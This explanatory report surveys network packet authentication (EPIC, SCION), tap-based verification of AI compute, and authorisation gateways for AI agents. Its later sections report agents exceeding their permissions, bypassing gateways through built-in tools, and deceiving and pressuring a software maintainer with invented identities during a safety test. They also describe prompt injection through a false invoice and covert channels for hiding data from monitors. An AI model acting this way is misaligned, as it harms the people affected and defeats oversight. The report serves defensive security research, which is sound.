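Speed is the main argument for using MACs instead of signatures, and size is a weaker one. An ECDSA signature in a common format takes 64 bytes, and every router on the route could check the same one. EPIC's security fields also take 64 bytes when a packet crosses eight networks, because each network needs its own tag.

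Dedicated hardware is faster still. According to Amodo Design, Nvidia claims that its network cards can encrypt and authenticate traffic at the full 400 gigabits a second as it passes through. When Amodo Design tried to use one to record traffic, the card reached only 162 gigabits a second, because every packet had to travel to the card's memory and back. The faster mode reports only whether a packet passed or failed, which would be enough for a router that only has to decide whether to drop the packet, though not for making a record.

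The practical solution is to use a signature once per session and a message authentication code on every packet. An authoriser might sign a statement that a certain machine may send data to a certain address until six o'clock. The network would check the signature and give the machine a secret key to tag its packets during the session. Averaged over a million packets, even a 220-microsecond signature check adds about 0.2 nanoseconds to each.

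### One packet through EPIC

A router in the middle of the internet handles traffic from far too many machines to store a secret key for each, so EPIC ("Every Packet Is Checked") has the router recalculate each key whenever it needs it.

Suppose a server in network A sends data to a machine in network C by way of network B. B has one secret, K, which all its border routers hold. To make a key for A, B feeds A's identifier into a pseudorandom function, which produces an output that nobody can predict without K. B then derives a key for the particular server in the same way:

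- key for network A = PRF(K, A)
- key for the server = PRF(key for network A, server's address)

B's routers can repeat this calculation at any moment, but the server doesn't have K, so it gets its key from a key server in network A. That key server has already obtained A's key from B over a connection protected by public-key cryptography. The keys last for about a day, so these slower exchanges are rare.

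B has also approved the route by issuing a hop authenticator. This is a 16-byte MAC, made with K, that covers the route's timestamp and expiry time, the connections through which packets enter and leave B, and an identifier for the neighbouring part of the route. The server collects one from each network on the route. It can then send a packet:

1. The server writes the current time into the packet.
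2. For each of the three networks, it computes MAC(server's key for that network; time, server's address, hop authenticator). It puts the first three bytes in the packet as that network's tag and keeps the next three for later. It also includes the first two bytes of each hop authenticator.
3. Using a key it shares with the receiving machine, the server adds a 16-byte MAC over the route, the time and the contents of the packet.
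4. When the packet reaches B, the router checks that it came in through the right connection, that the route has not expired and that the timestamp is recent, allowing for small errors in the clocks.
5. The router derives the server's key, rebuilds the hop authenticator from K and recomputes the tag. If the tag or the two bytes of the hop authenticator don't match, it drops the packet.
6. If everything matches, the router replaces the tag with the next three bytes of the same MAC and forwards the packet. Another system in B discards duplicates.
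7. The receiving machine checks the 16-byte MAC and returns the replaced tags. The server compares them with the bytes it kept, which shows whether each network handled the packet.

A three-byte tag has only about 16.8 million possible values, very few for a security check. SCION's ordinary tags are also three bytes long by default, and they stay the same for every packet on a route. Legner and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a one-gigabit link could find a valid tag by trial and error in under 10 seconds, then use it for any number of packets until the route expired. In EPIC the tag depends on the time and the sender, so a correct guess gets only one packet through. An attacker who already knew a route's other identifiers and filled a 400-gigabit link with guesses would get about two packets a second past one router. If two networks on the route checked their tags independently,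 getting a single packet past both would take months of guessing.

### Overheads and deployment

Legner and colleagues built a software router and tested it on a 40-gigabit link. The router took 445 to 460 nanoseconds to process each packet, whatever the packet's size and however many networks it crossed. Filling the link took four processor cores when packets carried 500 bytes of data and 16 cores when they carried 100. A fast software switch without these checks takes about 90 nanoseconds per packet, so EPIC was about five times slower. The test left out the system that discards duplicate packets, which engineers had demonstrated in software only on 10-gigabit links.

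EPIC adds 24 bytes to each packet, plus five for every network on the route. Routes on today's internet cross fewer than four networks on average, so EPIC would usually add at most 44 bytes, or about 3% of a large packet. ICING, an older design in which every network must consent to the whole route, adds 349 bytes on an eight-network route. Its software router took about 50 microseconds per packet on a ten-network route, roughly a hundred times as long as EPIC's.

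*FABRID* described SCION in 2023 as globally deployed and commercially available. Swiss banks use a SCION network for payments between them. An Internet-Draft, *draft-dekater-scion-dataplane*, specifies the packet format and the checks on routes, though such a draft is not an internet standard. SCION runs alongside the ordinary internet, which still carries almost all traffic, so a sender who can't get a SCION route can usually send the same data over the ordinary internet.

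SCION's everyday protection is also weaker than EPIC's. *EPIC for Hidden Paths*, documentation from Anapaya, which sells SCION products, warns that anyone who sees the tags on another machine's packets can reuse them until they expire, and offers EPIC as the remedy. A customer of a SCION network therefore can't assume that its routers check a fresh tag on every packet.

### What a valid tag proves

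When B's router accepts an EPIC packet, that is good evidence that the packet is recent, that B approved the route and that the packet came from the server named in it. The evidence about the server depends on network A, which also holds the server's keys and could send packets in its name. The router can't check that the contents are intact, because the tag it checks doesn't cover them. Only the receiving machine can do that, using the 16-byte MAC.

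The replaced tags show that the packet passed through the honest networks on its route. But as Bu and colleagues point out, proof that a packet took one path does not show that it avoided another, since a dishonest router can handle a packet without leaving a mark. If a treaty barred a company from sending an AI model outside Europe, a complete set of valid tags from European networks would not rule out a copy sent to another continent.

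A valid tag also doesn't indicate what the data means or how it will be used. If the server in network A runs a chatbot, routers will accept a piece of the chatbot's stolen weights as readily as an answer about tax law, provided both go to an approved address. Hackers who took over the server would have its keys, so they could also send packets with valid tags.

Controlling destinations can still make a model harder to steal. If a data centre could send data only to a short list of approved addresses, a thief would also need control of one of those addresses. The owner would need only an enforcement point on each cable leaving the building, not SCION or the cooperation of the world's networks.

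### Recording traffic instead of blocking it

Several proposals for verifying international agreements on AI rely on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, because a router must decide in nanoseconds and can't read encrypted data. An inspector working from the copy can take days and can demand the unencrypted original.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a procedure for two rival governments that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. A tap at the data centre computes a hash of each group of packets, signs it and sends it to the inspecting government, while the data centre's operator keeps the packets. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the packets they were computed from.

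The data goes into an isolated computing facility inside the operator's building. There, each side's trusted computers reassemble the messages, rerun the AI computation that supposedly produced them, and check the results against the agreed rules. Only the verdict leaves the facility. An operator who can't produce data matching a hash fails the inspection. If the rerun gives a different result, the two governments must work out whether cheating or a technical fault caused it.

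*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for collecting the hashes. The operator worries that the inspectors' tap might secretly send out more than hashes. A simple optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recompute every hash and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The gateway also overwrites parts of the packet headers and evens out the packets' timing, because the operator could hide messages in either.

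Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample. A one-terabyte model fills about 667 million packets of 1,500 bytes. If each hash covered 1,000 packets, the stolen model would leave about 667,000 hashes. Inspectors who checked one hash in every 100,000 at random would expect to pick six or seven from the stolen model, and the chance of missing them all would be about one in 800. But the model would already be gone by then. Sampling deters an operator who fears being caught, but it does little against a thief who needs to succeed only once and doesn't care who finds out.

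The volume of records is manageable if each hash covers many packets. On a full 400-gigabit link, one 16-byte hash per packet would take up 46 terabytes a day, while one per 1,000 packets would take up 46 gigabytes. Shorter hashes would save space but be unsafe, because with eight-byte hashes, two different packets would be expected to share a hash after about 5.4 billion packets, which a link full of minimum-size packets would carry in nine seconds.

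The operator has to store far more data. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and estimate that a chatbot service wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. At full load, the cluster would produce about 7 petabytes a day. They still judge the cost of storage negligible compared with that of a modern data centre.

Taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic. The hashing is nearly fast enough. In Amodo Design's tests, one 32-core server using either of two fast keyed hash functions kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or smaller. Each link would need roughly one such server.

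The complete gateway existed only as a design when Cankaya and colleagues published it in April 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, though they cite other groups' equipment that does similar packet rewriting at 100 gigabits a second. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar arrangement and also offers only a plan for a prototype. In that arrangement, inspectors would test how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output.

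An operator could combine the two approaches. The gateway already holds each packet briefly before releasing it, so engineers could add a rule that drops packets to unapproved addresses, and inspectors could use the hashes to examine the rest later. The rule would limit where a thief could send a model, and the inspections would make it riskier to misuse an approved address. Both would fail if data could leave the building by another route. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and sensors would find any hidden cable or radio transmitter, and leave that problem to others.

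## Can permission be checked for each action an AI agent takes?

An AI agent acts on the world through tool calls. Its language model writes a short structured request, such as an order to pay €4,200 into an account, and ordinary software carries it out. A check made before the software carries out the request can depend on the recipient and the amount, unlike a check on a chip or a network.

Agents have gained many more such tools since November 2024, when the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of 177,436 publicly available tools, in which the share that could change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% in the 15 months after the protocol's release.

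The software that developers use to build agents mostly controls which tools an agent has, not what it does with them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three widely used packages: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict the list of tools. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before the call runs. An agent with a refund tool can therefore choose the amount and the destination, unless the developer has added a separate check.

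### A permission for one call

The designs that researchers published in 2026 mostly treat the model as untrusted and give the decision to a gateway, a separate program that the agent cannot alter. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine this gateway with signed capabilities. Under their example policy for a bank, a payment would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a call to the payment tool and declares a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
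2. A policy engine outside the agent checks the request. The purpose must be one the policy allows for this tool, and the agent must already have permission to look up the account balance in the same session. The agent must also have a good enough record, and the recipient must come from a source the policy trusts. Finally, the new permission must not form a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.
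3. If the request passes every check, the engine signs a capability that names the agent, the action, the resource, the session and the purpose. This one expires after 30 seconds and covers a single call.
4. The agent presents the capability with its call. The gateway verifies the signature, the expiry time and the remaining budget of calls, confirms that the call matches the named action and resource, and passes it to the payment tool.

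If the engine refuses, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

The signature does not improve the decision to issue the capability, which depends entirely on the rules in step 2. The declared purpose, for instance, is weak evidence because the model supplies it. A deceived agent would declare, accurately in a sense, that it was paying a bill.

### An invoice with a false account number

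Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads a document that looks like a real supplier's invoice but contains a fraudster's account number and text presenting the new account as a routine change. The agent copies that number into its payment order.

An ordinary permission check would approve this order because the agent is genuine, it is allowed to use the payment tool, and the amount is within its limit. If the gateway checks nothing else, it will send the money to the fraudster under a valid permission.

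Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and it is confused when someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. AI agents are especially prone to this because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a document as the same kind of text, and it may follow instructions in either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) classes prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorisation, because the planted text can cause the agent to act with its user's authority.

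Sometimes the user is the one who lacks authority. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the salary database, but the agent can. Making the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own solves this problem. It wouldn't help with the invoice, because the finance department has the authority to pay whomever it likes.

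The company also cannot count on the model to refuse dangerous actions. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 recent models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times. One model refused every attack. Among the others that completed the test, the share of scenarios in which the model never attempted the dangerous action ranged from 38% to 75%. The share for the most expensive model was 50%.

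AgentCap tracks where each important value came from. For a payment, the policy marks the recipient as a protected argument and lists the sources that can justify it, such as the user's own instruction. The software records which values the agent received from each source. If the account number appears only in an untrusted document, the engine blocks the payment. The engine would accept the same number if the user had also typed it into the instruction.

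*MetaPermit* (2026) describes a different check, in which a separate language model answers a few fixed questions about each call, including whether its arguments match the user's request. A written policy then turns the answers into a decision. An attacker might fool this second model too, but would have to make it choose a particular answer from a short list.

If the user says only "pay this month's invoices", every account number comes from a document. A strict rule about where account numbers come from would refuse them all, including the genuine ones. The company therefore needs a trusted list of suppliers' account numbers. Mellafe Zuvic points out that no part of that list may come from a model's output, because the text that corrupts the payment could corrupt the list as well.

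Mellafe Zuvic's own gateway, ScopeGate, works from such a list. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that was told why each call was refused. Even a simple gateway can have bugs, though. An earlier version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers never count as larger than a limit.

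Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, suggest that the user could fix the recipient and the amount before the agent reads the invoice. The gateway would compare the payment with that commitment, which nothing in the invoice could change. This gives strong protection, but the user has to work out whom to pay and how much, which is a good part of the agent's job.

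### What researchers have tested

AgentCap and three other designs from the second half of 2026 apply the same general idea to different problems.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ focuses on who is asking. Each user message carries a message authentication code (MAC) that covers the user's identity, the session, the message's contents, a nonce and the time. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. A gateway on a separate machine applies that user's permissions and allows or refuses the call, instead of issuing a capability. A stranger who writes "the owner has approved this" in a shared chat doesn't gain the owner's permissions, because they can't produce the owner's MAC. But in the invoice case the request came from an authorised user, so the MAC would be valid and only a list of approved payees would stop the payment.

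Sambrook and Sovio describe a system for agents that sign documents and software. The signing key stays in a hardware keystore, which produces signatures without releasing the key. This prevents theft of the key, but the keystore can't check whether the user wanted a particular signature. So the user's software registers a hash of the approved document before the agent starts work, and the system won't sign anything that doesn't match. If no hash has been registered, a person must approve the request.

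*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of older capability-based networks to agents. It proposes giving each agent a "sidecar", a small program that intercepts every outgoing message and tool call. Fixed rules would decide the simple cases, and a second engine would handle those that depend on context, such as whether a booking service needs a customer's medical details. The sidecar could allow a request, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or refer it to a person. The paper presents this as a reference design and reports no implementation or test.

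| Design | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the design | Effect on legitimate work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | 949 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark | GPT-4o: 46% to 5%; GPT-5.4: 33% to 0% | 3 and 7 percentage points fewer tasks completed | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| AgentCap | 1,054 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark | GPT-4o: 23% to 9%; GPT-5.4: 12% to 0% | 12 and 6 points fewer | As above |
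| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | 8 scenarios on 15 models | Between 0% and 75%, depending on the model, to 0% | Not measured | At most 0.03 ms |
| aiAuthZ | 20 AgentDojo banking attacks on each of 2 models | 0% to 0% | 20 points fewer | Not reported separately |
| Hardware keystore (Sambrook and Sovio) | 144 trials on 3 models | 18% to 0% | None of 20 attempted tasks blocked | About 10 ms to 1.4 s |
| Sidecar (Tran and colleagues) | None | – | – | – |

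AgentCap's results are the most informative, because other researchers wrote the attacks and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao fixed their rules before running them. However, they ran each test only once, and they wrote the AgentDojo rules with access to descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, whereas a company can't foresee everything its staff will ask an agent to do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent on AgentDojo, an earlier system in which a model writes the rules for each task as it arises. With no attack under way, agents completed 68% of tasks under Progent and 78% under AgentCap.

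Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o, the older of the two models, aimed only to make the agent give a misleading answer, which involves no tool call for a gateway to check. In others, the rules didn't protect the argument that the attacker changed, or didn't mark the attacker's text as untrusted.

One mistaken refusal could also lead to others. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refusal. The example bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so a single mistaken refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block payments. Each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the current score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them before it could pay anyone again. A company could choose more lenient settings, but would then have to tolerate more attempts from a hijacked agent.

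The 0% for aiAuthZ across 15 models was to be expected, as Kodathala acknowledges, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the requests came from someone else. A better test used nine reconstructed incidents from a study in which researchers had spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. aiAuthZ blocked all nine. A version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four, because it couldn't tell an impostor from the owner when both used the same tool in the same way.

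On the banking tasks, no attack succeeded against either model, even without a gateway. aiAuthZ blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. On this test, the company would have lost some useful work without preventing any successful attack.

The keystore's 0% is almost mathematically certain when the user has registered a hash, because a different document won't match it. The more revealing tests removed the hash and relied on an AI judge, which was given the user's request and the name of the file to be signed. The judge caught every successful swap when the substitute file had an unrelated name. When Sambrook and Sovio gave the substitute a plausible name, similar to the expected contract's, the judge never blocked it in 60 trials. They conclude that safety in such cases depends on asking a person. In their tests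 of legitimate work, they approved the requests for approval automatically, so the results don't show how long people would take to respond or how carefully they would read each request after many in one day.

These systems faced few determined human attackers. Kodathala describes one exception, the Open Agent Passport, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents as a way to authorise each action in advance. In a public contest that offered a reward for breaking it, 879 attempts failed against a restrictive policy. A typical decision took 53 milliseconds because the system consulted a policy held online.

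Delays of this size would severely slow a router, but they hardly matter for an agent, because the models in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to produce each response. The exception is the keystore's AI judge, which adds about a second and can handle fewer than one request per second.

### Permitted steps, forbidden results

Checking each action separately can miss the harm that permitted actions do in combination, and better rules for single actions can't fix this. Suppose the company keeps a list of trusted suppliers, and the agent may both correct suppliers' details and pay anyone on the list. A false invoice could lead the agent to replace a supplier's account number with a fraudster's and then pay it. A gateway that checks only whether each call is permitted would allow both actions. Accountants give these two jobs to different people to prevent this kind of fraud.

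Acharya and Gupta call this capability chaining. Their example is an agent that is allowed to read files and send email, and can therefore leak a confidential file. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a policy that considers earlier calls, so it can block network traffic after an agent has read sensitive data, even though it would permit either step alone. AgentCap can prevent an agent from holding two conflicting permissions in one session. Such a rule would not catch an agent that changed the account number on Monday and made the payment in a new session on Tuesday.

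Whether an action is permitted can also depend on the order of the steps. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) imagine an agent repairing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the program and to send customers to the selected version, but it must record a review in between. The call that sends customers to the new version is the same whether or not the agent recorded the review. A gateway that keeps no record of earlier calls must therefore give the same answer in both cases, either allowing the violation or blocking the proper repair.

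Zhu and Wang propose authorising changes of plan as well as actions. A person or a trusted service first approves a formal description of the task, with its permitted sequences and forbidden outcomes. Whenever the agent changes its plan, a checker compares every sequence the new plan would allow with that description. In 48 constructed cases where an agent strayed from its task, a gateway that checked only the current action let the agent reach a forbidden state 33 times. Zhu and Wang's system stopped all 48 and let the agent finish all 48 matching legitimate tasks. A typical decision about a plan took 84 microseconds.

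Another checker had access to the agent's full history and planned steps but not the other details of its permission. It prevented every forbidden state but allowed 11 of the 48 improper plans. In five of these, the agent extended the task to resources outside its permission, and in another five it relied on an out-of-date approval.

Zhu and Wang built the cases themselves, so the figures don't show how often real agents stray in this way. Their method also needs a complete list of the relevant actions and states. They leave open how to produce one from an ordinary instruction such as "Sort out the supplier accounts before the audit", which doesn't specify the forbidden outcomes.

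Writing rules about combinations of permissions quickly becomes laborious as the number of permissions grows. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's software examined all 28 pairs in a customer-service policy with eight permissions. A policy with 100 permissions would have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. AgentCap also turns a ban on holding three kinds of permission together into a ban on each pair, which would block some harmless work. Even the eight-permission policy mistakenly included conflicting rules that would have prevented any agent from ever deleting a customer's record, though the software found the conflict before anyone used the policy.

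Small permitted amounts can also add up. A limit of €1,000 per payment does not prevent 50 payments of €900, which come to €45,000. A budget for the whole session would, but an attacker might spread the payments over several sessions or agents. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limiting such totals and enforcing the rules while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

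### Unwritten rules and other routes

Agents also exceed their permissions when nobody is attacking them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks in which an unauthorised shortcut looked useful but an agent could succeed without it. In one example, an agent has all it needs to draft a follow-up email but also searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The most capable of the 13 models they tested overstepped in 43–61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was usually unnecessary.

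Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Some of the tasks may also have been faulty, since reviewers checked 20 of them and found the proper route workable in only 70%. Some of the limits were unwritten professional norms, which are harder for a gateway to enforce. A gateway could easily block the mailbox search if someone had thought to write a rule against it.

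An agent can also easily bypass a gateway if it has other tools. Kodathala connected two agent programs to aiAuthZ but left on their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web. The models carried out the sensitive actions with those tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala recommends switching off the built-in tools, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and storing passwords on the gateway so that the agent never has them.

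Few people who run agents on their own computers are likely to have done all this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same working memory, which makes it harder to trace where a value came from. Detailed permissions for individual tools were uncommon. Only NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a restricted environment, fully controlled the agent's network connections.

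## Which harms would these checks prevent, and which would they let through?

Even if every check worked as intended, the system would stop only some of the harms that people worry about. Working as intended would mean that nobody could break a chip's lock or steal a signing key, every router dropped traffic that lacked permission, and a gateway examined each action an agent took.

| Case | Relevant check | Result | Why |
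|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a licensed chip | Chip licence | Prevented, once any stored licences run out | The authoriser refuses new licences for that chip |
| A developer trains a model without a licence for it | Chip licence | Prevented if the developer has no licences; doubtful if it has some for other work | A simple meter can't distinguish training from other computing |
| Someone copies a model to outside hardware | Network check, encryption of the model | Partly prevented | Routers block unapproved addresses, but a disk can leave by the door |
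| An agent contacts an unapproved server | Network check or gateway | Prevented | No permission exists for that address |
| An approved agent writes harmful code | Gateway, signature on the code | Let through | The agent, the action and the finished code all have valid permissions |
| An AI system persuades a person to do harm | Gateway, network check | Let through | The message is permitted, and the person carries out the harmful act |
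| An AI system hides information in permitted traffic | Network check, limits on traffic | Let through, but possible to slow | A valid message can carry a second meaning |

### Chips, copies and forbidden addresses

These checks would most clearly prevent the use of stolen chips. If a thief unplugs a server and takes it, a chip with Petrie's embedded off-switch won't work without a new licence, and the authoriser won't sign one once the owner has reported the theft. Petrie's firmware design is weaker against theft, because a thief who also took five unused seven-day licences could run the chip for about five weeks.

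A developer without any licences can't train a model on locked chips, but a developer with licences for something else is harder to stop. A company might obtain licences to run a chatbot and then use the same chips to train a new model, since an allowance of clock cycles would cover both. FlexHEG devices could stop a training run at an agreed total of operations, but they would allow a model trained just under that limit, however dangerous it was.

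These checks would prevent only some copying of models. Routers would block a direct transfer to an unapproved address, but an employee could carry the model out on a disk. If the owner had encrypted the weights so that only certain approved devices could use them, the copy would be unusable on any other device. Otherwise, whether the copy could run would depend on the machine that received it. A locked chip would need a licence, but a licence for a number of operations is valid for any model, and a chip outside the scheme would need no licence. After an incident involving its models, OpenAI restricted internet access and tightened control over model weights.

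The checks work best against an agent that tries to contact an unapproved server. If no permission exists for the address, the packets are not delivered, however capable the agent is and whatever its reason for connecting. This could have prevented some real incidents. Anthropic describes four cybersecurity tests in which its model, Claude, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If the network had required a signed permission for every destination, the same error would probably have left Claude with no connection.

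### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone approved a message, but not that the message is safe, because verifying the signature does not test what will happen when a machine acts on it.

Suppose a bank's coding agent adds a function to the bank's app that accepts the same secret password for every account. The agent runs on licensed chips, sends its work to the bank's own server and uses only tools it has permission to use. A hurried reviewer approves the change, and the bank signs the new version. Each customer's phone then verifies the signature and installs the update. The signature guarantees that nobody altered the code after the bank signed it, so it doesn't stop a flaw that was already there.

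This agent was authorised and produced the harm itself, whereas in the confused deputy problem an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its authority. The reviewer was the only defence. If an authoriser receives 10,000 requests a day, 20 of them harmful, and its reviewers catch 95% of those, one harmful request a day will leave with a valid signature, regardless of key length or verification speed.

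### A test in which the agents had permission

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, though the exercise did not call for it. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

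The agents reached the internet through a connection AISI had opened for them, and none broke out of the isolated system AISI ran them in. A chip licence would have made no difference, since AISI was a legitimate user, and a network check would have enforced the permission AISI had actually given.

A narrower permission could have helped. Sites that host software generally let visitors both download programs and submit changes, and a router can't tell the two apart in encrypted traffic. A gateway could allow downloads and refuse submissions, but only if somebody thought of that rule beforehand. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. It has since begun building finer network controls for these tests and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

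An authoriser might instead ask the agent whether its plan would hurt anyone. AISI's follow-up experiments suggest that the agent would often answer correctly and then carry out the plan anyway. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task in a simulation and added information to the model's notes suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. After 16, it still attacked in every run. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people.

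A gateway could try to use this inconsistency by putting the question to a separate copy of the model and refusing the action if the copy objected. That might well have stopped some of these attacks, but only if the gateway asked the right question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models. Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation, and a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning could accept them.

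UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is a good argument for enforcing limits outside the model, but someone still has to choose the limits.

### Persuasion over a permitted channel

The agent used the invented identities to try to get the maintainer to accept malicious code, which it had no authority to accept itself. If the maintainer had given in, the project would have accepted the code through its normal procedure, with approval from someone authorised to give it.

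An AI system that is allowed to talk to people can also get around these checks by persuading someone to act for it. A gateway can check who receives a message and how many messages the system sends, and it can block obvious threats. It has no comparable test for whether a well-written argument will lead an employee to transfer money or disclose a password. If the employee makes the transfer, it passes the bank's check because the employee is authorised to make it.

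Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that social media could require proof that an account belongs to a human. Such a rule would make it harder for one AI system to pose as many people, and might have made the false identities in the AISI test harder to create. It would not weaken a persuasive message from a system that identifies itself as AI, or stop a convinced reader from repeating the message under their own name.

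Omohundro argues in *Regulating AGI* that having people approve an AI system's actions makes those people targets for manipulation, bribery and blackmail. If one of them gave in, no machine could distinguish the resulting signature from one given honestly.

### Information hidden in permitted traffic

A message can be dangerous even when its apparent content is harmless. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer needs the results but wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and showed that it remains even after the computer blocks all unauthorised access.

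The most direct way for the program to leak data is to store it where the program's owner can collect it later. Something similar happened in the AISI test, where one agent left public messages on a software site and later agents found and used them. An operating system can close many such routes once its designers have identified every place where a program can leave information, but finding them all is harder than it sounds.

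In one of Lampson's examples, the program isn't allowed to write anything but can still send data to a second program. The computer prevents anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it. The first program holds a file open to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and the second reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. They use two more files as clocks to know when to move on to the next bit. Each step would pass a gateway's checks, because the programs only open files they have permission to open.

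Information can also leak through a message that the program is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services. If the bill can be any amount from €0.00 to €99.99, the choice among those 10,000 amounts conveys about 13 bits. Ten bills would convey about 130 bits, which is enough for a 128-bit encryption key, and every bill would be a genuine message to an approved recipient. Some digital signature algorithms have the same weakness, because the signer can hide a message in the random number that goes into each signature.

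A language model can hide far more information in its answers. Suppose an answer contains 100 places where either of two words would do. An accomplice who knows the code can read 100 bits from the choices, while everyone else sees an ordinary answer. Two such answers would be enough to leak the encryption key. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking it this way would take 80 billion answers. Hidden text is therefore a serious risk for leaking keys and passwords and for passing short instructions between agents, but it is a very slow way to steal a model.

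Lampson used the term covert channel for a route that nobody intended for communication. A program could alternate between heavy computing and heavy use of the disk, while an accomplice program on the same machine measured how much its own work slowed down. The signal would be faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code could carry information reliably as long as the effect wasn't zero.

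Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into each channel. To mask the bill, the customer calculates the price from published rates, and the vendor can only accept or refuse the job. To mask covert channels, the operating system has to make the program follow a pattern set by the customer, perhaps by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. The data-centre gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues applies the same principle by overwriting packet headers and evening out packet timing.

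Masking suits a bill much better than it suits an AI system's answer, because a customer who could specify every word in advance would not need the system. Masking covert channels also slows the computer. Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that closing the other routes need not slow a computer much, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty", in the words of lecture slides from Purdue University.

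The easier alternative, which Lampson also mentions, is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. If a data centre could send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief using the whole allowance would need 1,000 days to remove a one-terabyte model, but a 16-byte key would fit in the first packet. The limit must also cover every untrusted program that the confined one can call, so a single agent with an unrestricted tool could defeat the limit for every agent that can send it messages.

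### Permission in exchange for a proof

Approval does not guarantee safety, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines require a mathematical proof that an action satisfies a formal rule, and check the proof before acting. This would remove the need to trust the AI system that proposed the action or a reviewer's judgement.

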